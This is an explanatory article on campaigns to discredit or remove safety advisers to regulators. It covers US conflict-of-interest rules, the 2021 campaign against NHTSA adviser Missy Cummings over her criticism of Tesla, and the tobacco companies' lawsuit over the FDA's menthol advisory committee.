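# Campaigns to discredit or remove safety advisers to regulators

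## What safety advisers do and what counts as a conflict of interest

A safety adviser is an expert who advises a regulator on the risks of a product, either as a committee member or on the staff. Governments that regulate medicines, vehicles, chemicals, tobacco and, more recently, artificial intelligence seldom employ all the experts they need, so they bring in outsiders, such as professors who sit on a panel for a few days a year or engineers who join an agency for a year or two. People who know a product well enough to judge it have often worked in the industry, invested in it, or published an opinion of it.

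When an adviser has publicly criticised a product, its maker, a trade group, its enthusiasts or sympathetic officials sometimes mount a pressure campaign, a sustained effort to discredit, restrict or remove the adviser. They usually accuse the adviser of a conflict of interest, and sometimes they are right. Judging the accusation takes some knowledge of what the adviser can decide, what the law treats as a conflict, and what the law does about one.

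### The posts

An advisory committee is a panel of outside experts whose advice a US agency does not have to follow. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and, since 2009, tobacco products, has more than 30 of them. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how they work. Members often vote on questions such as whether to approve a drug, and the FDA then decides. Standing members serve up to four years, but the health secretary or the FDA commissioner can remove them sooner. Under *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, committee members across the government serve "at the pleasure of" whoever appointed them unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise. A campaign against a member therefore has to persuade only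 one official.

Some advisory committees' recommendations have legal consequences. For example, insurers must cover vaccines that the federal immunisation committee recommends. However, in *American Academy of Pediatrics et al. v. Kennedy et al*, federal judge Murphy (2026) quoted the Supreme Court's remark that a preventive-health panel "ceased to be an advisory committee" once Congress let it issue binding recommendations.

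A staff adviser works inside the agency and has closer access to the evidence and to the officials who decide, but usually cannot order a recall or approve a product. Career civil servants are normally harder to dismiss than people on temporary or political appointments, who lack their rights of notice and appeal. But an agency often doesn't need to dismiss an adviser to take them off a matter. Under a note in the Code of Federal Regulations, a supervisor may assign the work to someone else, even if the reason is a concern about impartiality that the formal ethics rule does not cover.

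The head of a testing unit, such as CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre (renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026), has more discretion than either. The head typically shapes what the unit tests and reports, and more senior officials can usually replace the head. The same shareholding is more worrying in a unit head than in one of many committee members. The FDA, for example, invited an average of about 29 members to each of the opioid-related meetings that GAO reviewed.

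Most expert members of advisory committees are "special government employees", temporary officials subject to the ethics laws. Others represent an industry, a union or a campaign group. Agencies expect these representatives to be partisan and do not review them for conflicts of interest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023). This difference matters for any complaint about double standards. The industry representative on an FDA drug panel cannot vote, which limits the harm a conflict could do.

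### Money and relationships

A financial conflict is a holding, fee or job whose value could change with the matter the adviser works on. Section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009 edition), makes it a crime for a federal employee, including a temporary one, to take part personally and substantially in a particular matter in which the employee knows they have a financial interest. Giving advice counts as taking part. The interests of a spouse, minor child, business partner, employer or prospective employer count as the employee's own.

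The link between the matter under review and the adviser's financial interest has to be "direct and predictable". The FDA's 2016 draft guidance, *Procedures for Evaluating Appearance Issues and Granting Authorizations for Participation*, defines "direct" as a close causal link and "predictable" as a real, not speculative, possibility. An interest can be a conflict whether it would bias the adviser for or against the product. In January 2025 an FDA panel met on an injection for leg pain from slipped discs, and one member owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. GAO reported that the FDA treated this as a financial conflict but let the member take part under a waiver, partly because the shares were less than 5 percent of the member's investments outside real estate.

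The second kind of conflict is the appearance of partiality, which arises when a relationship would lead a reasonable person to question the adviser's impartiality. Section 2635.502 of title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Personal and business relationships* (2025 edition), covers cases where a matter could affect the finances of someone in the adviser's household, or where the adviser has a "covered relationship" with a party to the matter. Covered relationships include those with close relatives, business partners, any employer or client of the past year, and any organisation in which the adviser is active. Paying membership dues does not count as being active. A catch-all clause extends the same procedure to other circumstances. The regulation gives the example of an official who tests a jet engine made by a division that the official's lifelong best friend runs.

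The main rule applies to matters with specific parties, such as an investigation of one company. *Impartiality in Performing Official Duties*, from the US public health agency, the CDC, lists cases, contracts, permits and licences as examples and excludes general rulemaking. An adviser who helps draft a standard for a whole industry therefore raises fewer questions under this rule than one who works on a single firm's recall.

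The reasonable-person test assumes someone who knows the relevant facts, and the FDA guidance quotes the federal ethics office, which excludes "the unreasonable, uninformed, or overly zealous". On that reading, a petition with many signatures does not create an appearance issue. But the FDA also weighs how sensitive a matter is, and is less likely to let a member with an appearance issue take part when public interest is high. A campaign that raises public interest can therefore still lead the FDA to exclude an adviser who has a real but minor tie.

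In the most notable court case on both rules, *Lorillard, Inc. v. U.S. Food & Drug Admin*, Leon (2014) applied them to a tobacco panel. An appeals court later vacated the ruling on other grounds.

### Published opinions

The third charge, a prior-opinion conflict, is that an adviser's published views disqualify them, even if they have no money or relationship at stake. The FDA has called this an "intellectual conflict of interest".

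Neither of the two federal rules lists a published opinion as a conflict. According to a note to the appearance rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, nothing in the rule should suggest that employees stay out of a matter because of their "political, religious, or moral views". The note may not cover technical judgements, such as "this braking system fails in the rain". The catch-all clause is also open-ended, and supervisors can still assign work to someone else.

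The FDA's practice has been less clear than its text. The "other circumstances" in its 2016 draft include a close friendship with a patent holder, past work on the product, and past involvement in a lawsuit about it. Published views are not on the list. Yet in *Comments on the FDA's Draft Guidance on Procedures for Evaluating Appearance Issues*, the consumer group Public Citizen and seven other groups objected that the agency routinely screened members for "intellectual bias", a phrase they could not find in the draft. Lenzer (2016), reporting for the medical journal *The BMJ*, read the draft itself as covering intellectual conflicts. The list better supports Public Citizen's reading, but the dispute shows how much discretion a catch-all gives an agency. As of March 2026 the draft had not been finalized.

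Under a separate requirement, a panel should include differing opinions. The U.S. Code, in its chapter *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023 edition), calls for membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the committee's functions. Congress must write this requirement into any law that sets up a committee, and officials who create committees themselves must follow it "to the extent" it applies.

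Courts have often found the phrase too vague to enforce, or have deferred heavily to the agency. In March 2026, however, Murphy (2026) found in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that the government had probably broken the requirement when it replaced a vaccine panel. His preliminary ruling rested mostly on his finding, on the evidence before him, that most of the new members lacked meaningful experience with vaccines. The requirement gives individual critics little protection, because it constrains the make-up of the whole panel and gives nobody a right to a seat. Still, it is hard to reconcile with a policy of excluding everyone who has taken a position.

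### The remedies

Disclosure is the mildest remedy for a conflict of interest. Before each relevant meeting, FDA committee members report their interests on a confidential form, and agency staff decide whether any of those interests poses a conflict.

An adviser who has declared a conflict may still take part if given a waiver, which is written permission to do so. The U.S. Code allows waivers for financial conflicts mainly when the interest is too small to be likely to affect the employee's integrity or, for advisory committee members only, when the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. If the problem is one of appearance, an agency can instead grant an authorisation when its interest in having the person take part outweighs the doubt about their impartiality. Agencies can also limit a member's role. The FDA draft mentions letting a member join the discussion but not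 vote, or give a presentation without joining the discussion.

Divestment means selling or giving up a holding to end a financial conflict. Recusal means staying out of particular matters while keeping the post. When the problem is a former employer, the appearance rule requires recusal for one year after the adviser resigned from that job. Removal ends the appointment. These remedies are only roughly in order of severity, since an adviser might well prefer sitting out a single meeting to selling shares at a loss.

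Agencies rarely need the harsher measures to deal with a declared interest. Across 17 meetings of the FDA's opioid-related committees between June 2018 and May 2025, GAO counted 496 invitations, 15 recusals, seven appearance authorisations and one waiver. GAO did not examine dismissals. These rules apply to existing American agencies, and a new AI oversight body could write stricter or looser ones.

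### Telling a sound claim from intimidation

Intimidation means using threats, harassment, surveillance or legal action to make an adviser suffer for taking part, whether or not the adviser's views are sound. Those responsible often present it as a concern about ethics. Five questions help to distinguish intimidation from a real ethics concern.

1. Is the fact true and material? An adviser either owns the shares or does not, and documents can settle it. Materiality takes more work: how large the holding is, and whether the regulator's decision would plausibly move its price.

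2. Do the critics apply the same standard to advisers friendly to the product? If a consulting fee from a rival disqualifies a critic, a fee from the maker should disqualify a supporter. Outsiders can check this only in part. The FDA publishes its financial waivers but not its appearance authorisations, and GAO found that it withdrew its guidance on judging financial conflicts in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026.

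3. Does the remedy fit the conflict? A demand for dismissal over a holding that the adviser could sell in an afternoon suggests that the holding is not the real objection.

4. Does the complaint go to an ethics office, or to the person's home and inbox? An ethics official can check a fact and order a remedy. A message to the adviser's family can do neither.

5. What did the adviser's critics stand to gain? A company facing a recall has an obvious motive, and so may an enthusiast who owns its stock. Motive does not make a claim false. It is a reason to check the claim against documents before acting on it.

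These questions apply to each complaint separately, because one campaign can include both a sound claim and intimidation. A company's lawyer may send the regulator an accurate letter about an adviser's shares in the same week that strangers threaten the adviser online. The adviser still has a conflict of interest in that case, even though the threats are inexcusable.

### An invented case

Suppose an engineer joins a US product-safety agency as a staff adviser. She owns $40,000 of shares in a firm that supplies cells for home batteries. Two years earlier, she wrote an article calling a battery with a rival firm's cells a fire hazard. The agency opens an investigation into that battery and assigns her to the investigation. The manufacturer writes to the agency asking it to remove her, citing both the shares and the article. Some of the battery's owners post her home address.

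The complaint about the shares is sound if a recall would send orders to the firm she has invested in. In a market with two main suppliers it probably would, and she then commits an offence if she knowingly works on the investigation while she holds the stock. If the firm is a large conglomerate and cells are a small part of its sales, an ethics official might grant a waiver because her interest is insubstantial. The agency's need for her expertise would not justify a waiver, because only committee members can get one on that ground. Selling the shares solves the problem for this investigation and for later ones. Recusal also solves it, but if most of the agency's work concerns batteries, she could no longer do the job she came to do. If she had already worked on the case before anyone noticed the shares, a colleague would have to redo that part. Removal would be proportionate if she hid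 the holding, or if she refused to sell and recusal left her with nothing useful to do.

Selling the shares does not address the article, and neither federal rule requires her to stay out because of it. The agency can put the article on the record and have a second engineer check her analysis. If the investigation relies on tests she ran herself, someone else should assess them, following the principle in the FDA draft that a member should not review her own work. If she had been a committee member, the agency could also have made sure the panel included qualified people who interpret the fire data differently.

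The posting of her address raises no ethics question about her, and the agency's security staff and the police should act on it whether or not she has sold the shares.

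## The campaign against a self-driving car critic at the US road safety agency

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the United States, investigates suspected defects and can order recalls. In October 2021 it chose Mary "Missy" Cummings, an engineering professor at Duke University, as its senior adviser for safety. Cummings had been one of the US Navy's first female fighter pilots, and at Duke she ran a laboratory that studied how people use automated machines. The laboratory had tested Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers and brakes but needs an attentive driver. Cummings had said publicly that Autopilot was unsafe.

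NHTSA had already opened an investigation into Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas hit stopped emergency vehicles, and Tesla had until 22 October to hand over data. *Why Elon Musk, Tesla Fans Are Freaking Out* (Gilboy, 2021) explained that Cummings was joining on a "temporary assignment" under a programme that lends outside experts to federal agencies. As an adviser, she could influence the investigation but not decide it.

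### A week on Twitter

News of the appointment spread on Tuesday 19 October. Tesla supporters on Twitter began posting about Cummings's past criticism, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, joined in, writing, "Objectively, her track record is extremely biased against Tesla." Cummings replied that she would be "happy to sit down and talk with you anytime." According to McFarland's (2021) CNN report, *Tesla fan attacks on government’s new safety advisor are ‘calculated,’* Musk did not answer her on Twitter or explain the charge.

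Within about a day, supporters calling themselves Autopilot Users for Progress had started a Change.org petition asking the president, the vice president, NHTSA and the federal personnel office to review the appointment. By Wednesday afternoon it had almost 10,000 signatures, according to Bloomberg News' *Tesla Fans, Musk in Uproar as NHTSA Taps ‘Biased’ Safety Adviser* (2021). The car news site autoevolution later counted a little under 23,000 and thought the petition had stalled, but McFarland reported more than 28,000 on 26 October, and the fan site Tesla North's *NHTSA Removes Safety Advisor ‘Missy’ Cummings from Tesla-Related Matters* (2022) gave a final figure of over 35,000. Change.org took the petition down after Cummings's lawyers threatened legal action for defamation.

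NHTSA said it was "delighted to welcome" her, and Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg said Musk was "welcome to call me if he's concerned." Tesla did not respond to reporters' questions about her. On an earnings call that Wednesday, its vice president of engineering, Lars Moravy, said the company expected and embraced scrutiny of its products.

Meanwhile, someone set up a Twitter account impersonating Cummings. According to autoevolution, the impersonator threatened to take away Musk's test version of "Full Self-Driving", Tesla's more advanced system, because "her" company could not compete. Musk replied "Noooo" on 21 October. He was probably playing along with a joke and may well have known the account was fake, but his reply showed the invented threat to some of his more than 61 million followers. Twitter declined to remove the account, and Cummings deleted her own.

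By then she was receiving a flood of abusive messages, including death threats. Much of the abuse was about her being a woman. She posted the worst threats on LinkedIn and hired personal security, according to an October 2023 profile on Autoblog.

Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, defended her. The board investigates crashes and makes recommendations, while NHTSA writes the rules for cars. Homendy told CNN that the backlash was "a calculated attempt to distract from the real safety issues". She said both agencies dealt with other carmakers and did not get that response from them. Homendy was also in a dispute with Tesla. The day before the interview, she had written to the company to complain that it had not acted on the board's recommendations, which included limiting where drivers could use Autopilot.

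### The petitioners' case

The petitioners had two main complaints, one about money and one about things Cummings had written.

She sat on the board of Veoneer, a Swedish supplier of driver-assistance technology, and owned shares in it. Veoneer's products included lidar, a sensor that uses lasers to build a three-dimensional map of a car's surroundings. Musk had called lidar a "fool's errand", and by 2021 Autopilot relied on cameras alone. As Hetzner (2021) pointed out in *Tesla bulls—and Elon Musk, too—are in open revolt*, Veoneer's annual report had named Tesla as a possible competitor in autonomous driving. If NHTSA decided that cameras were not enough, companies that sold other sensors could expect more business.

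Accounts differ on how much Cummings received from Veoneer. Aregay, in *Calls For President Biden To Fire Anti-Tesla NHTSA Head*, summarised the petitioners as saying that she had received Veoneer shares worth $400,000. *NHTSA Safety Advisor Dr. Mary “Missy” Cummings ordered to recuse herself*, published by the Canadian fan site Drive Tesla Canada, incorrectly described the same figure as her salary. According to Veoneer's *Annual Report* for 2021, an ordinary outside director earned $240,000 for a full year, half of it in stock. Cummings received $90,000 in cash that year and a stock award valued at $120,000.

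The $400,000 figure may have understated the value of her shares. Gilboy put her holding at 25,911 shares, which would have been worth about $960,000 at the $37 a share that a group led by the chipmaker Qualcomm had just agreed to pay for Veoneer.

Her posts about Tesla were blunt. In 2018 she wrote that "the only killer robot out there is @elonmusk's Tesla". In 2019 she called Autopilot "unreliable and unsafe" and said NHTSA should require Tesla to turn it off. She later joked that a student who worked on her Autopilot experiments deserved hazard pay. When someone on Twitter proposed a contest between her and Musk, she replied that another Tesla critic "would be there to hold me back" and attached an animation of a woman punching a man out of his chair.

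The petitioners emphasized the punch, but Electrek, a news site that covers electric cars, read it as a joke about not holding back in a debate, which seems right. Their claim that she was a member of TSLAQ, a loose online network of Tesla critics and investors betting against the company's stock, had even weaker support. Electrek explained that they inferred this from her use of a list, shared by some of those critics, for blocking pro-Tesla accounts.

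The post about turning Autopilot off deserved more attention than the punch. NHTSA's investigators had to decide whether Autopilot had a safety defect and, if so, what Tesla should do about it. Cummings had already publicly answered both questions. In an interview the year before her appointment, she had also said that any car relying on computer vision was "terribly flawed". A fair-minded Tesla engineer could doubt that new evidence would change her mind.

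Her defenders replied that the agency wanted her for her expertise. Mahmood Hikmet, whose Twitter thread autoevolution summarised, stressed that officials could accept, adapt or ignore her advice. Gilboy noted that Waymo and Cruise, then two of the leading robotaxi companies, also considered lidar necessary, so her view of the sensor was not unusual. NHTSA also needed the help. In 2018 Cummings had complained that nobody on its staff would understand how to set up tests of self-driving cars.

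### What she gave up

Even writers who disliked the campaign thought she had to address her ties to Veoneer. Gilboy wrote that she should divest before starting work, and Electrek wrote that she should probably leave the board.

According to Veoneer's *Form 8-K* (2021), a notice to investors, she resigned as a director on 25 October, effective 1 November, to take the NHTSA post. In January 2022 Drive Tesla Canada observed that Veoneer's website still listed her as a director, but the website was out of date.

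Cummings also lost money by resigning. That May, Veoneer had granted each outside director 5,263 stock units that would turn into shares a year later if the director was still on the board. She forfeited all the units she still held, and that year's grant alone was worth about $195,000 at the takeover price.

It is less clear what happened to the shares she already owned. Veoneer's *Form 4* (2021), the notice that company insiders file when their holdings change, is dated the day she left, but the forfeited units would be enough to explain the filing. Whether she kept the shares matters for judging the recusal, because leaving a board does not end a financial conflict if the director keeps the stock.

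### The recusal

In January 2022, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that NHTSA had ordered Cummings to recuse herself from all matters involving Tesla. A spokesperson for the Transportation Department, which oversees NHTSA, confirmed the recusal. Cummings kept her post and could still work on other companies' systems.

Sources differ on what caused the order. Drive Tesla Canada had reason to celebrate the petition but called its effect "unclear". The Autoblog profile blamed "whinging from Tesla" but cited no letter, call or official as evidence. An ordinary ethics review could have produced the same result. On 20 October, before the petition had reached 10,000 signatures, Bloomberg News already expected the government to resolve any conflicts of interest before she started. The campaign may also have influenced such a review by making officials more cautious about a case they would otherwise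 have let pass. A dated ethics memo, or a record of what Tesla said to the department, could settle the question.

Steven Cliff, Biden's nominee to run NHTSA, had his confirmation hearing on 16 December 2021 and then answered written questions from senators of both parties. None of the written questions were about Cummings. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Questions for the Record* (2021), Republicans asked about self-driving rules, fuel economy and drunk driving. In his answers to Democrats, which the committee also published, Cliff called the Tesla investigation "a high priority" and promised to be "thorough, fair and accurate". The agency's public account of the recusal therefore consists of little more than the spokesperson's confirmation.

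Some of Cummings's colleagues wanted her involved. On 8 December, Sandt, Dumbaugh and colleagues (2021) told Buttigieg in *CSCRS Letter of Support for Missy Cummings* that she had "a deep understanding of sound science". All seven signatories belonged to a road-safety research group where she had worked since 2016, so they knew her work well but were not neutral judges of it.

### Judging the complaints

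The five questions from the previous section give different answers for Veoneer, for the posts and for the threats.

The complaint about Veoneer was factually correct, and it was a valid objection for as long as she stayed on the board, because US law treats a company's financial interests as a government employee's own if the employee is one of its directors. It is less clear that an Autopilot investigation would have moved the price of her shares, because once the buyers had agreed to pay $37 a share in cash, the price depended mainly on whether the sale went through. A sensor rule for the whole industry would have been more of a concern, especially if the sale had collapsed.

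Her resignation dealt with most of this. The appearance rule would still have kept her out of cases in which Veoneer was a party for a year, but the Autopilot investigation concerned Tesla. If she had sold her shares, it is hard to see how her past tie to Veoneer could justify a recusal from Tesla matters alone, though the recusal makes more sense if she had kept them.

Her posts are a better explanation for the recusal. Her technical criticism was not a listed conflict, and excluding everyone who had found fault with Autopilot would have ruled out many of the people who had tested it. But some of her posts were about Musk personally. A public feud with the head of the company is roughly the opposite of the friendship in the appearance rule's jet-engine example, and the rule's catch-all clause is broad enough to cover it. The recusal was defensible on this ground, though it deprived NHTSA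 of her advice on Tesla, the company on which it needed that advice most. A milder option was to let her analyse the crash data and have a second expert check her work.

The petitioners preferred that her assignment end, but they also offered NHTSA the alternative of taking "appropriate measures". Their request was reasonable, and they sent it to offices that could act on it. The people who sent her death threats and the impersonator who made up statements in her name were engaging in intimidation.

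Many of Cummings's critics stood to gain from a weaker regulator. Tesla charged $10,000 for "Full Self-Driving", and Musk expected the software to bring in tens of billions of dollars. Sandy Munro, an engineer with a popular YouTube channel, called her a "hired gun for the luddites of mediocrity". Gilboy noted that Munro owned Tesla stock.

A later appointment gives some idea of whether officials apply the same standard to people the industry likes better. In September 2025 the Senate confirmed Jonathan Morrison, a lawyer who had reportedly worked on Apple's self-driving car project, as head of NHTSA. *Self-Driving Cars Will Be Regulated by an Industry Insider* (2025), an article in the left-wing magazine Jacobin based on his ethics disclosures, says the government let him keep his Apple stock. The comparison is imperfect because a different administration made that decision, and because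 Apple had given up on building a car in 2024, so NHTSA's work affects its share price less. But Morrison runs the agency, whereas Cummings was an adviser on loan from a university.

### What the posts can show

Public posts are good evidence of what people said and when. They show that Musk was responding to complaints other users had already made, and how fast the petition grew. They are weaker evidence of who signed it, because a count of 35,000 does not distinguish Tesla owners from shareholders, or Americans from anyone else. Some people also signed after reading false accounts of the job, such as Aregay's claim that Cummings was going to lead NHTSA.

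The posts don't prove that Tesla organised the campaign. Electrek thought a well-known pro-Tesla blogger had written the petition, because it mentioned a lawsuit, but the blogger could have done so without instructions from the company. Musk's followers could also have acted on a hint from him without any private contact. Homendy was describing a motive when she called the attacks "calculated", and she gave CNN no evidence of planning.

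A more specific allegation of pressure by Tesla comes from a separate dispute. According to Tesla North, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that a Tesla lawyer told the law firm Cooley in late 2021 to fire one of its lawyers or lose Tesla's business. The Cooley lawyer had previously worked for the US financial regulator and had interviewed Musk during an investigation of him. Cooley refused, and Tesla then began replacing the firm or adding other lawyers in several cases. If the report is right, Tesla was willing to try to get a former regulator fired, but that doesn't show it did the same to Cummings. Only private records, such as company emails or the Transportation Department's correspondence, are likely to reveal whether it did.

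### Autopilot after the recusal

NHTSA continued its investigation without Cummings. In June 2022, about five months after news of the recusal, the agency upgraded it to an "engineering analysis", a stage that can lead to a recall. Investigators were examining a question in Cummings's speciality, whether Autopilot increased "human factors or behavioral safety risks" by making drivers less watchful (Fortune, 2022).

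In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen Autopilot's safeguards against inattentive driving. NHTSA soon doubted that the fix worked. It sent Tesla an 18-page letter asking how the company had used the science of human behaviour in designing Autopilot, and which jobs there involved evaluating it (Michigan Public, 2024). So the agency could still ask the sort of question Cummings would have asked. Her advice might have led to an earlier recall or a better fix, but there is no way to test that.

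Cummings moved to George Mason University, where she studied robotaxis. In a 2023 paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, she compared reported crashes of Waymo and Cruise cars in California with national estimates for human drivers. She found that, per mile, Waymo's cars had about four times as many nonfatal crashes as human drivers, and Cruise's had about eight times as many.

Cruise objected that people leave many minor crashes unreported, and that driving is harder in San Francisco than in the country as a whole. It estimated that its cars had 54 percent fewer crashes than human drivers in comparable conditions. Steven Shladover, a research engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, criticised both sides in the Autoblog profile. Cruise's figures implied that the average ride-hail driver crashes twice a year, which he found "pretty extreme". He also thought Cummings had assumed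 too low a crash rate for human drivers in San Francisco, and that the truth was "probably somewhere in between".

The paper weakens one of the petitioners' claims and supports another. They had accused her of singling out Tesla and favouring lidar, but the paper criticised two companies that used lidar, and she had left Veoneer's board almost two years earlier. Shladover, however, thought she had made an error that made self-driving cars look worse, as a Tesla supporter would have predicted.

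### NHTSA's capacity since 2021

NHTSA built up its own expertise. In an interview reproduced in Value the Markets' *Departing US road safety chief says agency has the people and knowhow*, its departing chief said the agency had added about 150 people since January 2021 and set up an Office of Automation Safety. An agency with its own software engineers depends less on a single professor on loan, so a campaign against any one expert does less damage.

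But staff specialists are exposed to a different kind of pressure. In 2025 Musk became a close adviser to President Trump and oversaw the administration's drive to shrink the federal government. The reporter David Shepardson noted that NHTSA had open investigations into Musk's company at the time. This was a far larger conflict of interest than a seat on Veoneer's board. In 2021 Musk could only complain in public about an adviser to the agency, but now he had a say in the size of the government that employed its staff.

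The agency has continued to examine Tesla. On 3 September 2026 the company began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a few Cybercabs, cars that have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an audit of an estimated 1,000 vehicles the same day. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and Tesla had certified that the Cybercab met every applicable federal safety standard. In NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), investigators said they would examine the technical data behind the certification, including how far Tesla had relied on deciding that some standards did not apply.

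Cliff explained to senators that a manufacturer may certify a car that cannot go through the standard tests, provided it can show by other means that it took "reasonable care". To decide whether Tesla did so, NHTSA needs people who can follow the reasoning of the company's engineers and find mistakes in it.

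## Tobacco companies' challenges to expert panels

Tobacco companies' disputes with expert advisers are much better documented than Mary Cummings's recusal from Tesla matters, which the Transportation Department has barely explained. In 2011 two companies sued the FDA over its choice of advisers, and the judge made detailed findings about how those advisers earned their money. An older dispute concerned a panel on passive smoking, and later lawsuits made the industry's internal papers public.

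### The menthol committee

In 2009 Congress told the FDA to set up a Tobacco Products Scientific Advisory Committee. It has nine voting members and three nonvoting members who represent cigarette makers and tobacco growers. Voting members may not take money from a tobacco business while they serve or in the 18 months before, but Congress did not set the same restriction on money from companies that sell products for quitting tobacco.

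Congress also set the committee's first task, which was to report within a year on how menthol cigarettes affect public health. About three in ten American smokers used menthols, so a great deal of money depended on the findings.

The FDA named the voting members in March 2010. The lawsuit concerned three of them. Leon set out the facts about their work in his opinion, and these were largely undisputed.

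Neal Benowitz, a pharmacologist at the University of California, San Francisco, had advised drug companies on nicotine replacement and other stop-smoking drugs since the 1980s. He kept consulting for affiliates of Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline while on the committee. Lawyers suing tobacco companies had also listed him as an expert witness in 585 pending cases. Jack Henningfield, an addiction researcher at the consultancy Pinney Associates, also advised GlaxoSmithKline, owned part of a company developing a nicotine-replacement product, and was due to testify in 350 cases. Jonathan Samet, the epidemiologist who chaired the committee, had weaker ties. GlaxoSmithKline had given him at least six grants and Pfizer had paid him fees until 2009, but he was not consulting for either company and was due to testify in only two cases.

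Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris, raised the first objections within weeks of the appointments. In March 2010 it sent the FDA a 16-page letter asking the agency to withdraw four of the nine because of "irreconcilable biases", according to a news story by Duff Wilson. The FDA refused.

In June the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) asked the health department's inspector general to investigate Benowitz and Henningfield. CREW's main argument was that a panel that excludes people with financial ties to cigarette companies should also exclude people with ties to drug companies, according to Daily Torch's *CREW Asks HHS IG to Investigate Tobacco Panel's Conflicts of Interest* (2010). Reason's *Good Conflicts of Interest vs. Bad Conflicts of Interest* quotes CREW's director, Melanie Sloan, as saying that "loathing tobacco companies does not justify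 ignoring clear conflicts of interest".

CREW's complaint was partly linked to the industry's, since Sloan attached Altria's letter to it. But people with no sympathy for cigarette makers shared the concern. The blog GoozNews (2010), whose author had spent five years campaigning to remove conflicted advisers from FDA panels, called it "a tad uncomfortable" to be on the same side as the tobacco industry.

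Lorillard and R.J. Reynolds, two makers of menthol cigarettes, sued the FDA, the health department and three senior officials on 25 February 2011, but did not sue the scientists. According to *Lawsuit Alleges Bias and Conflicts of Interest in FDA's Tobacco Products Scientific Advisory Committee* (Clissold, 2011), the companies wanted the court to bring the committee's membership into line with the law and stop the FDA from acting on the committee's advice.

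The committee adopted its report three weeks later and a final version in July. It found that menthol makes people more likely to start smoking and less likely to quit, but it did not find enough evidence that a menthol cigarette harms a smoker more than an ordinary one. It concluded that removing menthol cigarettes from the market "would benefit the public health" but did not recommend any particular regulation.

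### Leon's ruling

On 21 July 2014 Leon ruled for the companies. He reasoned that if the FDA banned menthol cigarettes, some smokers would try to quit and would buy more stop-smoking drugs, and the makers of those drugs would then want more advice from the advisers who consulted for them. The health department's ethics official had concluded that nobody could determine that even an outright ban would raise demand for such products. Leon answered "Please!" and pointed out that the committee had said in its own report that it expected many menthol smokers to try to quit.

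He was probably right about sales. The inference that higher sales would bring more consulting fees is weaker, because Benowitz advised on drug design, and a company that sells more gum does not necessarily need more design advice. Henningfield's part-ownership of a nicotine-replacement company was a clearer conflict. The FDA itself had recused him from meetings on dissolvable tobacco in July 2011 because of that company, and it is hard to see why the same holding did not matter for menthol.

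Leon also found that Benowitz and Henningfield had a financial conflict because of their court work. The FDA had asked only whether the committee's advice could affect an adviser's fees in a given case. Leon thought this too narrow, because both men expected to give similar evidence in hundreds of cases, some of it about menthol. They could lose future work if a report contradicted their evidence, so they had "a financial incentive in protecting their opinions". He added that the law does not disqualify every scientist who has testified.

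He treated Samet inconsistently. On menthol, he counted the prospect of future fees from drug companies as a financial conflict, but on dissolvable tobacco he accepted that past work alone could not create a conflict and cleared Samet.

Leon then found an appearance of partiality in all three cases and criticised the FDA for never answering the companies' objections on this point. His reasoning here is less convincing, because the appearance rule mainly covers matters with specific parties and he did not explain how a report on menthol, which affected a whole industry, fitted that description. He also treated newspaper columns and complaints from outside groups as "strong evidence" of an appearance conflict. If press criticism counts as evidence, a company can help to create evidence for its own case, and Altria's objections had reached *The Wall Street Journal* by April 2010.

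Leon ordered the FDA to reconstitute the committee and barred it from using the menthol report, which he called "at a minimum, suspect, and, at worst, untrustworthy". He inferred this from the members' conflicts and identified no scientific error in the report. FDA staff had reached similar conclusions about menthol in a separate evaluation published in 2013, which makes it less likely that the three advisers' income determined the result.

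### Expertise or bias

The companies had also argued that the three advisers had already made up their minds. Leon said he did not need to decide whether they had, so he did not rule that published opinions disqualify an adviser. He also left open the companies' claim that the committee was unbalanced.

That claim had worried Public Citizen, which filed a brief for itself and 13 other organisations early in the case. According to Public Citizen, the companies believed that a committee was unlawful if it included scientists with opinions relevant to its work, unless members with pro-tobacco opinions balanced them. Public Citizen replied that the law does not permit judges to assess experts' scientific views in this way.

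This is a good objection to the companies' argument but a weaker one to Leon's ruling, which rested on financial conflicts. Still, his reasoning about testimony comes close to treating expertise as bias. Courts want witnesses who have studied a question and reached a firm view. If being paid to explain that view in future cases is a financial conflict, the scientists courts trust most on menthol will often be unable to advise on it.

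The law professor Micah Berman wrote in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Update on FDA Tobacco Litigation* that the FDA needs the same expertise that gets people hired as consultants and witnesses. He argued that excluding those people would "dramatically thin the pool".

Berman also noted that, to show the advisers had a conflict of interest, the companies had to say that stop-smoking products were "in direct competition" with tobacco for adult smokers' money. This admission was awkward because the industry had long claimed that its advertising only encouraged smokers to switch brands and that it had no interest in whether they quit.

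The two sides also disagreed about the special rule against tobacco money. Leon thought that if Congress regarded past payments from tobacco companies as a conflict, it made sense to treat payments from their competitors the same way. Health groups argued in a brief to the appeals court, published as Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *R.J. Reynolds v. US FDA* (2015), that Congress knew how to apply the general conflict rules and had deliberately treated this committee differently. Their reading explains why the special rule covers only tobacco money, but not why Congress would have wanted to exempt someone like Henningfield, who owned part of a competing business, from the ordinary law on financial conflicts.

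### The appeal

A three-judge appeals panel unanimously threw out Leon's judgment on 15 January 2016. Williams (2016), in *Lorillard, Inc., et al v. U.S. Food and Drug Admin., et al*, held that the companies lacked standing, the right to sue in federal court, because they had not shown an injury that had already happened or was imminent. The court found all three injuries they claimed too remote.

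The first was a greater risk that the FDA would restrict menthol. The FDA had not issued a final rule, and it was required only to consider the committee's report before writing one. If it did, the companies could object to the report then, including for bias.

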